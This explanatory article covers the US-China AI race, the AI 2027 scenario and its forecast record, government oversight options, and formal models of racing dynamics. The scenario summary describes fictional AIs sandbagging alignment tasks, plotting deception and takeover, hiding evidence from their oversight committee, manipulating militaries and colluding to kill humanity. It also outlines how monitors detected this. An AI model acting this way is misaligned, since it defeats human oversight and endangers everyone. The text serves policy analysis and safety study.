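# The US-China AI race towards 2027 and government oversight of frontier AI development

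## What is the US-China AI race, and who takes part in it?

The US-China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence and gain economic and military strength from it. Private companies do most of the building in both countries, while the two governments influence the race through funding, trade rules, espionage and military contracts. In November 2026, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that "both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US Congressional Committee accuses China*, 2026). This is an American committee's view of both governments, and its claim about China is much harder for outsiders to check.

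The word "race" covers two contests, which Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, separates in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. One is the struggle between states for economic and military supremacy. The other is a race to build AI that outthinks people, which Beall sees as humanity competing against its own creations. A country can compete hard in the first, by selling cheap models or putting AI into factories and weapons, without entering the second. Beall wants the United States to win the first without causing a disaster in the second.

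### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers train these systems on vast amounts of text and practice tasks, using specialized chips. The chips and their processing power are called compute, which analysts measure in operations or as a share of the world's total. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025).

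Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough compute can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights has the whole product. Some developers give the weights away by releasing "open-weight" models, which anyone may download.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Policy documents often don't clearly distinguish the two. When a congressional commission called for an AGI program in 2024, it defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes superintelligence.

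Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers cannot write aims directly into a model, so they reward some behavior in training, discourage other behavior, and watch what the model does. A model that behaves well under observation may have the intended aims, or it may have learned to look good to its graders.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes dangers that arise before release, which is when public debate tends to start. A spy could steal the weights of a model in internal use, the developer's staff could misuse it, or a capable enough model could escape human control before training ends.

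### Research automation and the progress multiplier

The most important internal use is AI research automation, which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) expresses its effect as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as its researchers would make in a week and a half without AI.

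The measure covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it is well below the speedup of any single step. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that makes writing research code about a hundred times faster. They estimate that research overall would go only five times faster, because somebody still has to choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results.

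Now take a multiplier of 10. In one calendar month the company makes ten ordinary months of algorithmic progress, meaning that it learns to get more capability out of the same chips. Its supply of chips does not speed up. Factories and power plants take as long to build as before, so compute grows by one ordinary month's worth. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, which gives

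0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

Overall progress runs a little over five times faster, and the scenario rounds this to five.

A multiplier measures relative speed, so a higher one also means that good ideas run out sooner. If human researchers would exhaust them after five to ten years, an AI workforce with a multiplier of 100 would do so in 18 to 37 days and then stall. Whether automation sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems improving their successors, depends heavily on how much progress is possible before that point, which the forecasters do not claim to know. Assuming that AI surpassed the best human programmers in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland put their median date for superintelligence at April 2028, with an 80 percent range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

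### Why a short lead looks decisive

The multiplier makes a six-month lead matter more in AI than in most military technologies, where such a lead means little because the rival fields something similar before the leader can exploit it. Suppose two AI developers are six months apart. The leader reaches a multiplier of 10, and the follower, still working at ordinary speed, needs another six months to get there. In that time the leader makes 60 months of algorithmic progress and the follower makes six, so the gap grows from six months of ordinary research to five years. It would grow further if the multiplier kept climbing. In the 2025 forecasts, the multiplier rises from 5 when AI outdoes the best programmers to 25 when it outdoes the best AI researchers.

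A defense planner who accepts this has to ask what a country could do with five years of extra progress. In *AI 2027*, officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or become so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

This reasoning could fail in several ways. The follower might steal the leader's weights and immediately gain the same multiplier. The leader might run out of algorithmic ideas and have to wait for chips while the follower catches up. Armed forces also need time to turn better software into working weapons and plans, and the multiplier does not shorten procurement. But a planner cannot rule out the dangerous case in advance, which is enough to make a short lead look worth having.

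### The participants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI among their competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that private firms have developed frontier AI with very little government oversight, which is unusual compared with nuclear weapons and spaceflight, where the state was deeply involved from early on.

Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which publish the weights of many of their models. A joint report by House committees, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), says Chinese open-weight models perform near the frontier and describes their spread as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. An annex covers Zhipu and the cyberspace force of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. The committees wrote to persuade Congress to act, so their account of Chinese intentions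 deserves more caution than their observation that American firms use these models widely.

In the US government, the White House decides how aggressively to compete with China. It sets policy on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad. It can also invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Pentagon buys AI and plans for wars in which both sides have it. The intelligence agencies try to find out how far China has come and help protect American secrets from Chinese spies. The government's main testing center for frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress holds hearings, passes laws, and takes advice from a standing commission on China.

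In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction, and even privately owned companies have little room to defy it. Beijing has begun to treat AI models as strategic goods. In November 2026, a news bulletin from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a congressional commission, reported proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models.

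### How the contest came to be called a race

People were talking about an AI arms race before any of the documents below were written, but the American policy debate takes its present terms from three of them, which appeared over ten months.

In June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay declaring that "the AGI race has begun." Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, for a combined tenfold annual gain, and turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks would add to it. If these trends continued, he argued, by 2027 AI would make another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which made AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGI copies could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence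 to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and so predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

These forecasts date from mid-2024 and drew immediate objections. Axios (2024) brought them to a wider audience in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, including the prediction that superintelligence would become the country's "most important national defense project". Kannegieter (2024) replied in Lawfare, a legal and security journal, that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed much closer scrutiny.

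The idea gained some official backing five months later, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report on November 19, 2024. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

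The name recalls the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb, but the proposed mechanism was closer to ordinary procurement. The commission wanted multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the "first mover" on AGI and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The commission's recommendations are not binding, but its report put the word "racing" into a formal proposal to Congress when it was far from clear that China was racing toward the same thing.

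*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with four co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival month by month as AI takes over AI research and the US government gets involved. It shares much with Aschenbrenner's account, including automated research, Chinese spies and a US government that recognizes the stakes late. But Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues described how racing could end with humans losing control. They said the scenario was a prediction, not a recommendation.

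Even so, Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which also reported the group's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Meanwhile, it had become common to describe the two countries as rivals in AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the commission (USCC), opens by describing them as "locked in a contest over artificial intelligence".

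### Why people name 2027

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode of their forecasts). Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were later. The title led many readers to think, mistakenly, that they expected AGI in 2027. The mode and median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and no other year more than 15 percent, has 2027 as the mode but thinks it 80 percent likely that AGI will arrive in some other year.

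When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. The AI Futures Project gives these figures in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which it wrote because several newspapers had reported that it confidently predicted 2027 and then retreated.

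The estimates have since moved in both directions. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to December 2030, and Lifland's to 2035. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Full coding automation is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

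Others also name 2027, though they are a minority. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the most bullish people at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke of 2027 and 2028, while an aggregate of prediction markets gave even odds of AGI by 2030. In a 2023 survey, now badly dated, AI academics' median estimate was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, the best-known sources for 2027, both worked at OpenAI and extended much the same trends in compute and algorithms, so their agreement on the year adds little to what either forecast shows alone.

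## What do governments do in the AI 2027 scenario, and how has it held up?

*AI 2027* calls the leading American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The US government begins as OpenBrain's customer, and within about a year it has government people on the company's management committee. China's leaders take control of their industry sooner and more completely. Both governments mostly react to new information, which usually reaches them late.

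### How Kokotajlo and his colleagues built the scenario

AI 2027 draws on trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, on comments from outside experts, and on tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies and decide turn by turn what to do. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They first finished the ending in which the race continues. They then wrote a more hopeful ending from nearly the same starting point, and found it harder because they were steering towards a good outcome from a bad position.

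Exercises like these are good at exposing gaps in a story. A player acting for the White House has to make a specific decision, such as whether to halt a project, using only what the other players have revealed. But an exercise that starts with AI about to automate research cannot test whether AI will do so, and it cannot estimate the probability of the whole story. If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and *AI 2027* has many more than ten steps.

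The forecasters mostly extended existing trends for 2025 and 2026. They were much less sure about the period from 2027 onward, when AI speeds up its own development and nearly all the government action takes place. They thought progress in that period could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than the scenario describes. There is some evidence that Kokotajlo is good at this kind of forecasting. A rougher scenario he wrote in August 2021 anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs, though his group says it also got many things wrong.

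The group recommends neither ending. In July 2026, it proposed that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", Axios reported.

### Washington moves in by stages

In late 2026 the Pentagon starts hiring OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research, although procurement rules slow the process. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and uses it only internally. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do: 200 OpenBrain staff, ten of whom work on alignment (making the model's aims match the intended ones), and 50 federal officials. Several of the 250 are spying for China.

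In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the US AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it. AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to do so. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Somebody raises nationalization, and a staffer drafts a memo for the President with options from business as usual to a full takeover. Advisers from the technology industry warn that a takeover would ruin what makes the company valuable. The President sides with them and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract.

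Chinese agents then steal Agent-2's weights. In response, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. In May the government requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some employees who sympathize with AI safety. It targets the last group because they might become whistleblowers, so a measure against Chinese spies also removes some of the people most likely to warn the government about misalignment.

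Allies learn even less. OpenBrain promised to show its models to Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the promise doesn't cover models used only internally.

By August AI systems are visibly doing most of the research, and the White House concentrates on winning. It tightens export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also makes plans in case America's lead shrinks. One plan would use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon also draws up a last-resort plan for military strikes on Chinese data centers. A much smaller group plans for an AI that escapes control, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. Diplomats consider what an arms control treaty might look like, but most officials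 would rather lengthen the lead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, calls the result a "defense-contractor-like relationship", which falls short of nationalization. Officials have considerable control over who can enter the building but very little independent knowledge of the model. When the President asks in August whether the AIs are really on America's side, OpenBrain provides the reassurance.

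In October, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times* containing evidence that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model, is working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. Instead, it amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which company leaders and government officials jointly manage the project.

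### China centralizes first

In AI 2027, China begins nationalizing AI research in mid-2026, when it has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary has long distrusted software companies but decides that the country can no longer stay out of the race. Companies first share ideas, and later model weights and data centers. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone, a huge data center with secure housing and offices at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

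Centralization helps China keep secrets and pool scarce chips, but it doesn't increase its supply of chips. China's leaders therefore plan to steal a model from OpenBrain. They expect to succeed only once before OpenBrain improves its defenses, so they must choose between taking Agent-1 now for a modest gain and waiting for a better model that their spies might no longer be able to reach. They wait for Agent-2, which the thieves copy in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours, using an insider's credentials.

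China's theft of Agent-2 speeds up DeepCent's research for a few months, until OpenBrain's next models surpass it. After the United States catches the last spy, China has to rely on its own training runs, with far less compute. Its doves propose another theft, while its hawks propose action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also wants a treaty more because it is behind, but its overtures in August fail because American officials see little reason to freeze a race they are winning.

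### What a two-month lead is worth

In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI compute. All American companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. Weighting algorithms and compute equally, as before, puts OpenBrain's overall progress at 13 times normal speed and DeepCent's at 5.5 times. DeepCent's pace is a little under half of OpenBrain's, which fits the scenario's text.

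DeepCent is also two months behind. One way to read this is that DeepCent has now reached the point where OpenBrain stood in June. The gap is then whatever OpenBrain achieved between June and August, while its multiplier rose from 10 to 25. If the rise was steady, the average was 17.5, and the lead is worth

2 × 17.5 = 35 ordinary research months,

or nearly three years of algorithmic work by humans without AI. A multiplier of 25 for the whole period would make it 50 months. On another reading, two months is the time DeepCent would need to reach OpenBrain's present position at its own multiplier of 10, which makes the lead worth only 20.

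All three figures assume that good ideas do not run out and that DeepCent steals nothing more. If both multipliers then stayed constant for two more months, OpenBrain would add 50 ordinary months of progress and DeepCent 20, widening the gap by 30.

By the same arithmetic, if OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent would need three and a half months to close a gap of 35 ordinary months with a multiplier of 10 (two months on the lowest estimate, five on the highest). A month of testing would use up less than a third of OpenBrain's lead on the middle estimate, and half of it on the lowest. That is a better position than "two months behind" suggests. The risks are that the pause has no clear end or that DeepCent gets faster in the meantime.

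### The committee's vote

Both endings start with the same committee reviewing the same evidence about Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain uses its predecessor, Agent-3, to monitor it. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Tools that read the model's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover.

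The evidence against Agent-4 may have an innocent explanation, since the tools raise false alarms and a model doing alignment research has to think about deception. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, while others call the evidence inconclusive and point out that DeepCent is close behind. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring. The short version of *AI 2027* observes that the company leaders and defense officials making the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

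In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Some retraining removes the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that the committee never sees any. In November, China's General Secretary, who now fears both American power and his own country's AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while they are winning, and the President agrees.

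By mid-2028 the officials still have to approve high-level decisions, but they nearly always accept what Agent-5 recommends. In *AI 2027*, December 2027 was probably the last month when humans could have kept control. The American and Chinese AIs each get factories and robot armies by persuading their own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. They then negotiate a peace treaty under which both countries hand control to a new AI that the two AIs design together. The new AI is loyal to those two AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

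In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way, a difference that two people changing their minds would explain. The committee starts with a modest step, locking the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, so they have to write to one another in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of the model about its past work. The copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough proof to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that humans can read and speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

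The delay lets DeepCent catch up with OpenBrain by December. To compensate, the President uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The companies' leaders agree in return for places in the merged project, so the White House avoids a legal fight.

The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI. These rules protect the members from one another but give the public no comparable protection. When voters ask in the 2028 campaign who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions the committee without giving details.

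The committee does little to bring about peace with China in this ending. American and Chinese negotiators discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on none of them. The President later chooses a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose". War is averted in mid-2028 because DeepCent's misaligned AI secretly betrays the Chinese government to the American AI in return for resources in space. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the ten to twenty people on the committee ever give up their power, and describes both outcomes as plausible.

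The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, praises the scenario but rejects its slowdown ending. MIRI's review, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede much of this. They describe the slowdown's technical assumptions as optimistic, and in a footnote to the chapter before the committee's vote, they call it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all, in which case there would have been no vote. Detecting misalignment depends heavily on whether models still reason in readable English when they automate research. In the scenario they stop in March 2027, and the forecasters acknowledge that humans would notice misalignment far more easily if this did not happen.

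### Grading the scenario

The forecasters first formally compared their predictions with reality in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
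| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the forecasters averaged their results. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about compute, where reality was mostly on pace. To keep compute from dominating, they averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The forecasters also graded themselves, though they published the individual results.

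The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65 percent of that speed, it would take 49 months, until mid-2029. The group also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow. Allowing for this, it estimated that the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

By August 2026 the forecasters had raised their estimate of AI progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at 75 percent, a leading company would fully automate its coding in mid-2027, only a few months later than in the scenario. Their own forecasts moved slightly earlier. Hacking ability had come sooner than expected. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, which resembles what Agent-2 does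 in early 2027 in the scenario.

They called the mid-2026 section on China a miss. They had seen no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring compute its overriding priority, and thought they would probably have heard if it had. The scenario's six-month Chinese lag looked about right, since one index put the lag at roughly four months. The scenario therefore forecast China's technology better than its politics, which drive much of the American response in the story.

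How close the American companies are to each other also matters for the plot. With one clear leader, the White House knows which company to brief and guard, and which should receive the other companies' chips. If three companies are within a month of each other, a pause at one lets another American company take the lead long before China benefits. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, explores this case by giving OpenBrain two domestic rivals that trail it by a month.

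### The argument over the dates

The most damaging criticism has been of the curve behind the scenario's dates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. When *AI 2027* appeared, METR had found that horizons for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecasters assumed that the doublings might keep getting faster, in which case by March 2027 AI could handle software tasks that take people years.

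A great deal hangs on that assumption. Take a model that can do one-hour tasks, and let its horizon double every four months. After 40 months it has doubled ten times, and the model can do tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Now let each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

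so by the same date the horizon is infinite. It would be infinite at 40 months even if the model had started with one-minute tasks. A forecaster who picks the second curve has settled most of the answer before looking at how capable present models are, and a few years of data cannot reliably tell the two curves apart.

The forecasters responded by revising their work several times. In July 2025 they changed the model, which pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. They later admitted that the time-horizon graph published with the scenario contained an error, and replaced it. The correction also affects the scenario's grade. Actual time horizons were growing at 66 percent of the pace in the original graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a corrected central projection. The 66 percent figure is the fairer test of the scenario as published, because readers in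 April 2025 saw only the original, steeper curve.

By August 2026 the group had conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full coding automation, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. It now relies mainly on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of the forecast assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for full automation at 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so full automation would arrive in spring 2028.

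This method is easier to check, but it depends on the uplift developers get from AI, which nobody measures well. METR's randomized trial of early-2025 tools found that experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. A later METR study put the uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated it at about 4 on average. Kokotajlo's formula predicts full coding automation in late 2029 if the starting uplift is 1.1, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

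### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research about 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026. The best public evidence on the actual speedup comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how its own researchers use coding agents. Working without help in October, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the complex code that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, TechRadar).

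An agent's success rate doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If researchers did only two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents instantly completed 46 percent of the work, research would go 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85 times faster, close to the scenario's figure. The true gain must be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, spend time checking the results and have to wait for experiments to run. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and if that continues, the gain will soon reach the scenario's figure.

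A second piece of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. They estimated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

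This is what one would expect if AI had started to accelerate research, but a backlog of ordinary human work and unused compute, coming into use together, could produce the same pattern. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a backlog is the cause, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up, but less than a year of data cannot show whether it will. Loss also leaves out the later stage of training, in which models practice tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan (2026) makes this point for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes the company's own loss curve, and warns against treating loss as a complete measure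 of capability.

Broader test scores raise a similar doubt. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's comment thread still active in 2026, examines an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. The blogger suspects that both gained from the same new method of training models to reason, which Anthropic adopted at scale later. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's jump, but OpenAI's similar jump came before agents were much use. If automation were compounding, the same company should speed up repeatedly, and these data do not yet show that.

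Google DeepMind's statements about whether AI is speeding up its own development seem to conflict. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and although AI wrote most of its production code, about 88 percent of code changes still needed human steering or contributions. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Something may have changed between the two statements, or they may use different standards, but outsiders don't have the data to tell which.

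Independent testing may not settle the matter either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Overall, the evidence supports a real but modest acceleration at some companies, but it is too weak to show whether that acceleration is compounding. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3 in January 2027 to 10 in June. An official relying on quarterly company reports would receive one or two in that time.

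## Why would rivals speed up when both see the danger?

Two governments can both know that rushing is dangerous and still rush, even if neither wants a fight. Scholars of international relations call one form of this problem the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbors become less safe and arm too, leaving everyone with more weapons but no more security. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the classic version in 1978. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note that the dilemma is especially likely when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

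It is hard to tell whether a rival's AI is meant for defence or attack, and how capable it is. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what AI can do are imprecise too. A government that cannot tell how far its rival has got would be prudent to assume that the rival is close.

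*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anybody else has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but racing gives both sides reasons to hide their work.

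In an ordinary arms race, new weapons mainly threaten the other side. A misaligned superintelligence would also threaten its builder, but the oldest formal model of an AI race suggests why this shared danger might not slow the rivals down.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability equal to its own s and otherwise ends in disaster, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

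A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. At µ = 1, the largest possible difference in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

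Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would give the second team an expected payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

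The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, which is the highest level that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent, even though the team that was most capable from the start still wins.

Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), as long as µ is below e. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, it is 1 − µ/(en) for µ below en. If each team knows only its own, it is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) for µ below en − e + 1. The paper has separate formulas for higher values of µ. At µ = 1 they give the following chances of disaster:

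| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. It is always safest for teams to know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to take risks. When enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own.

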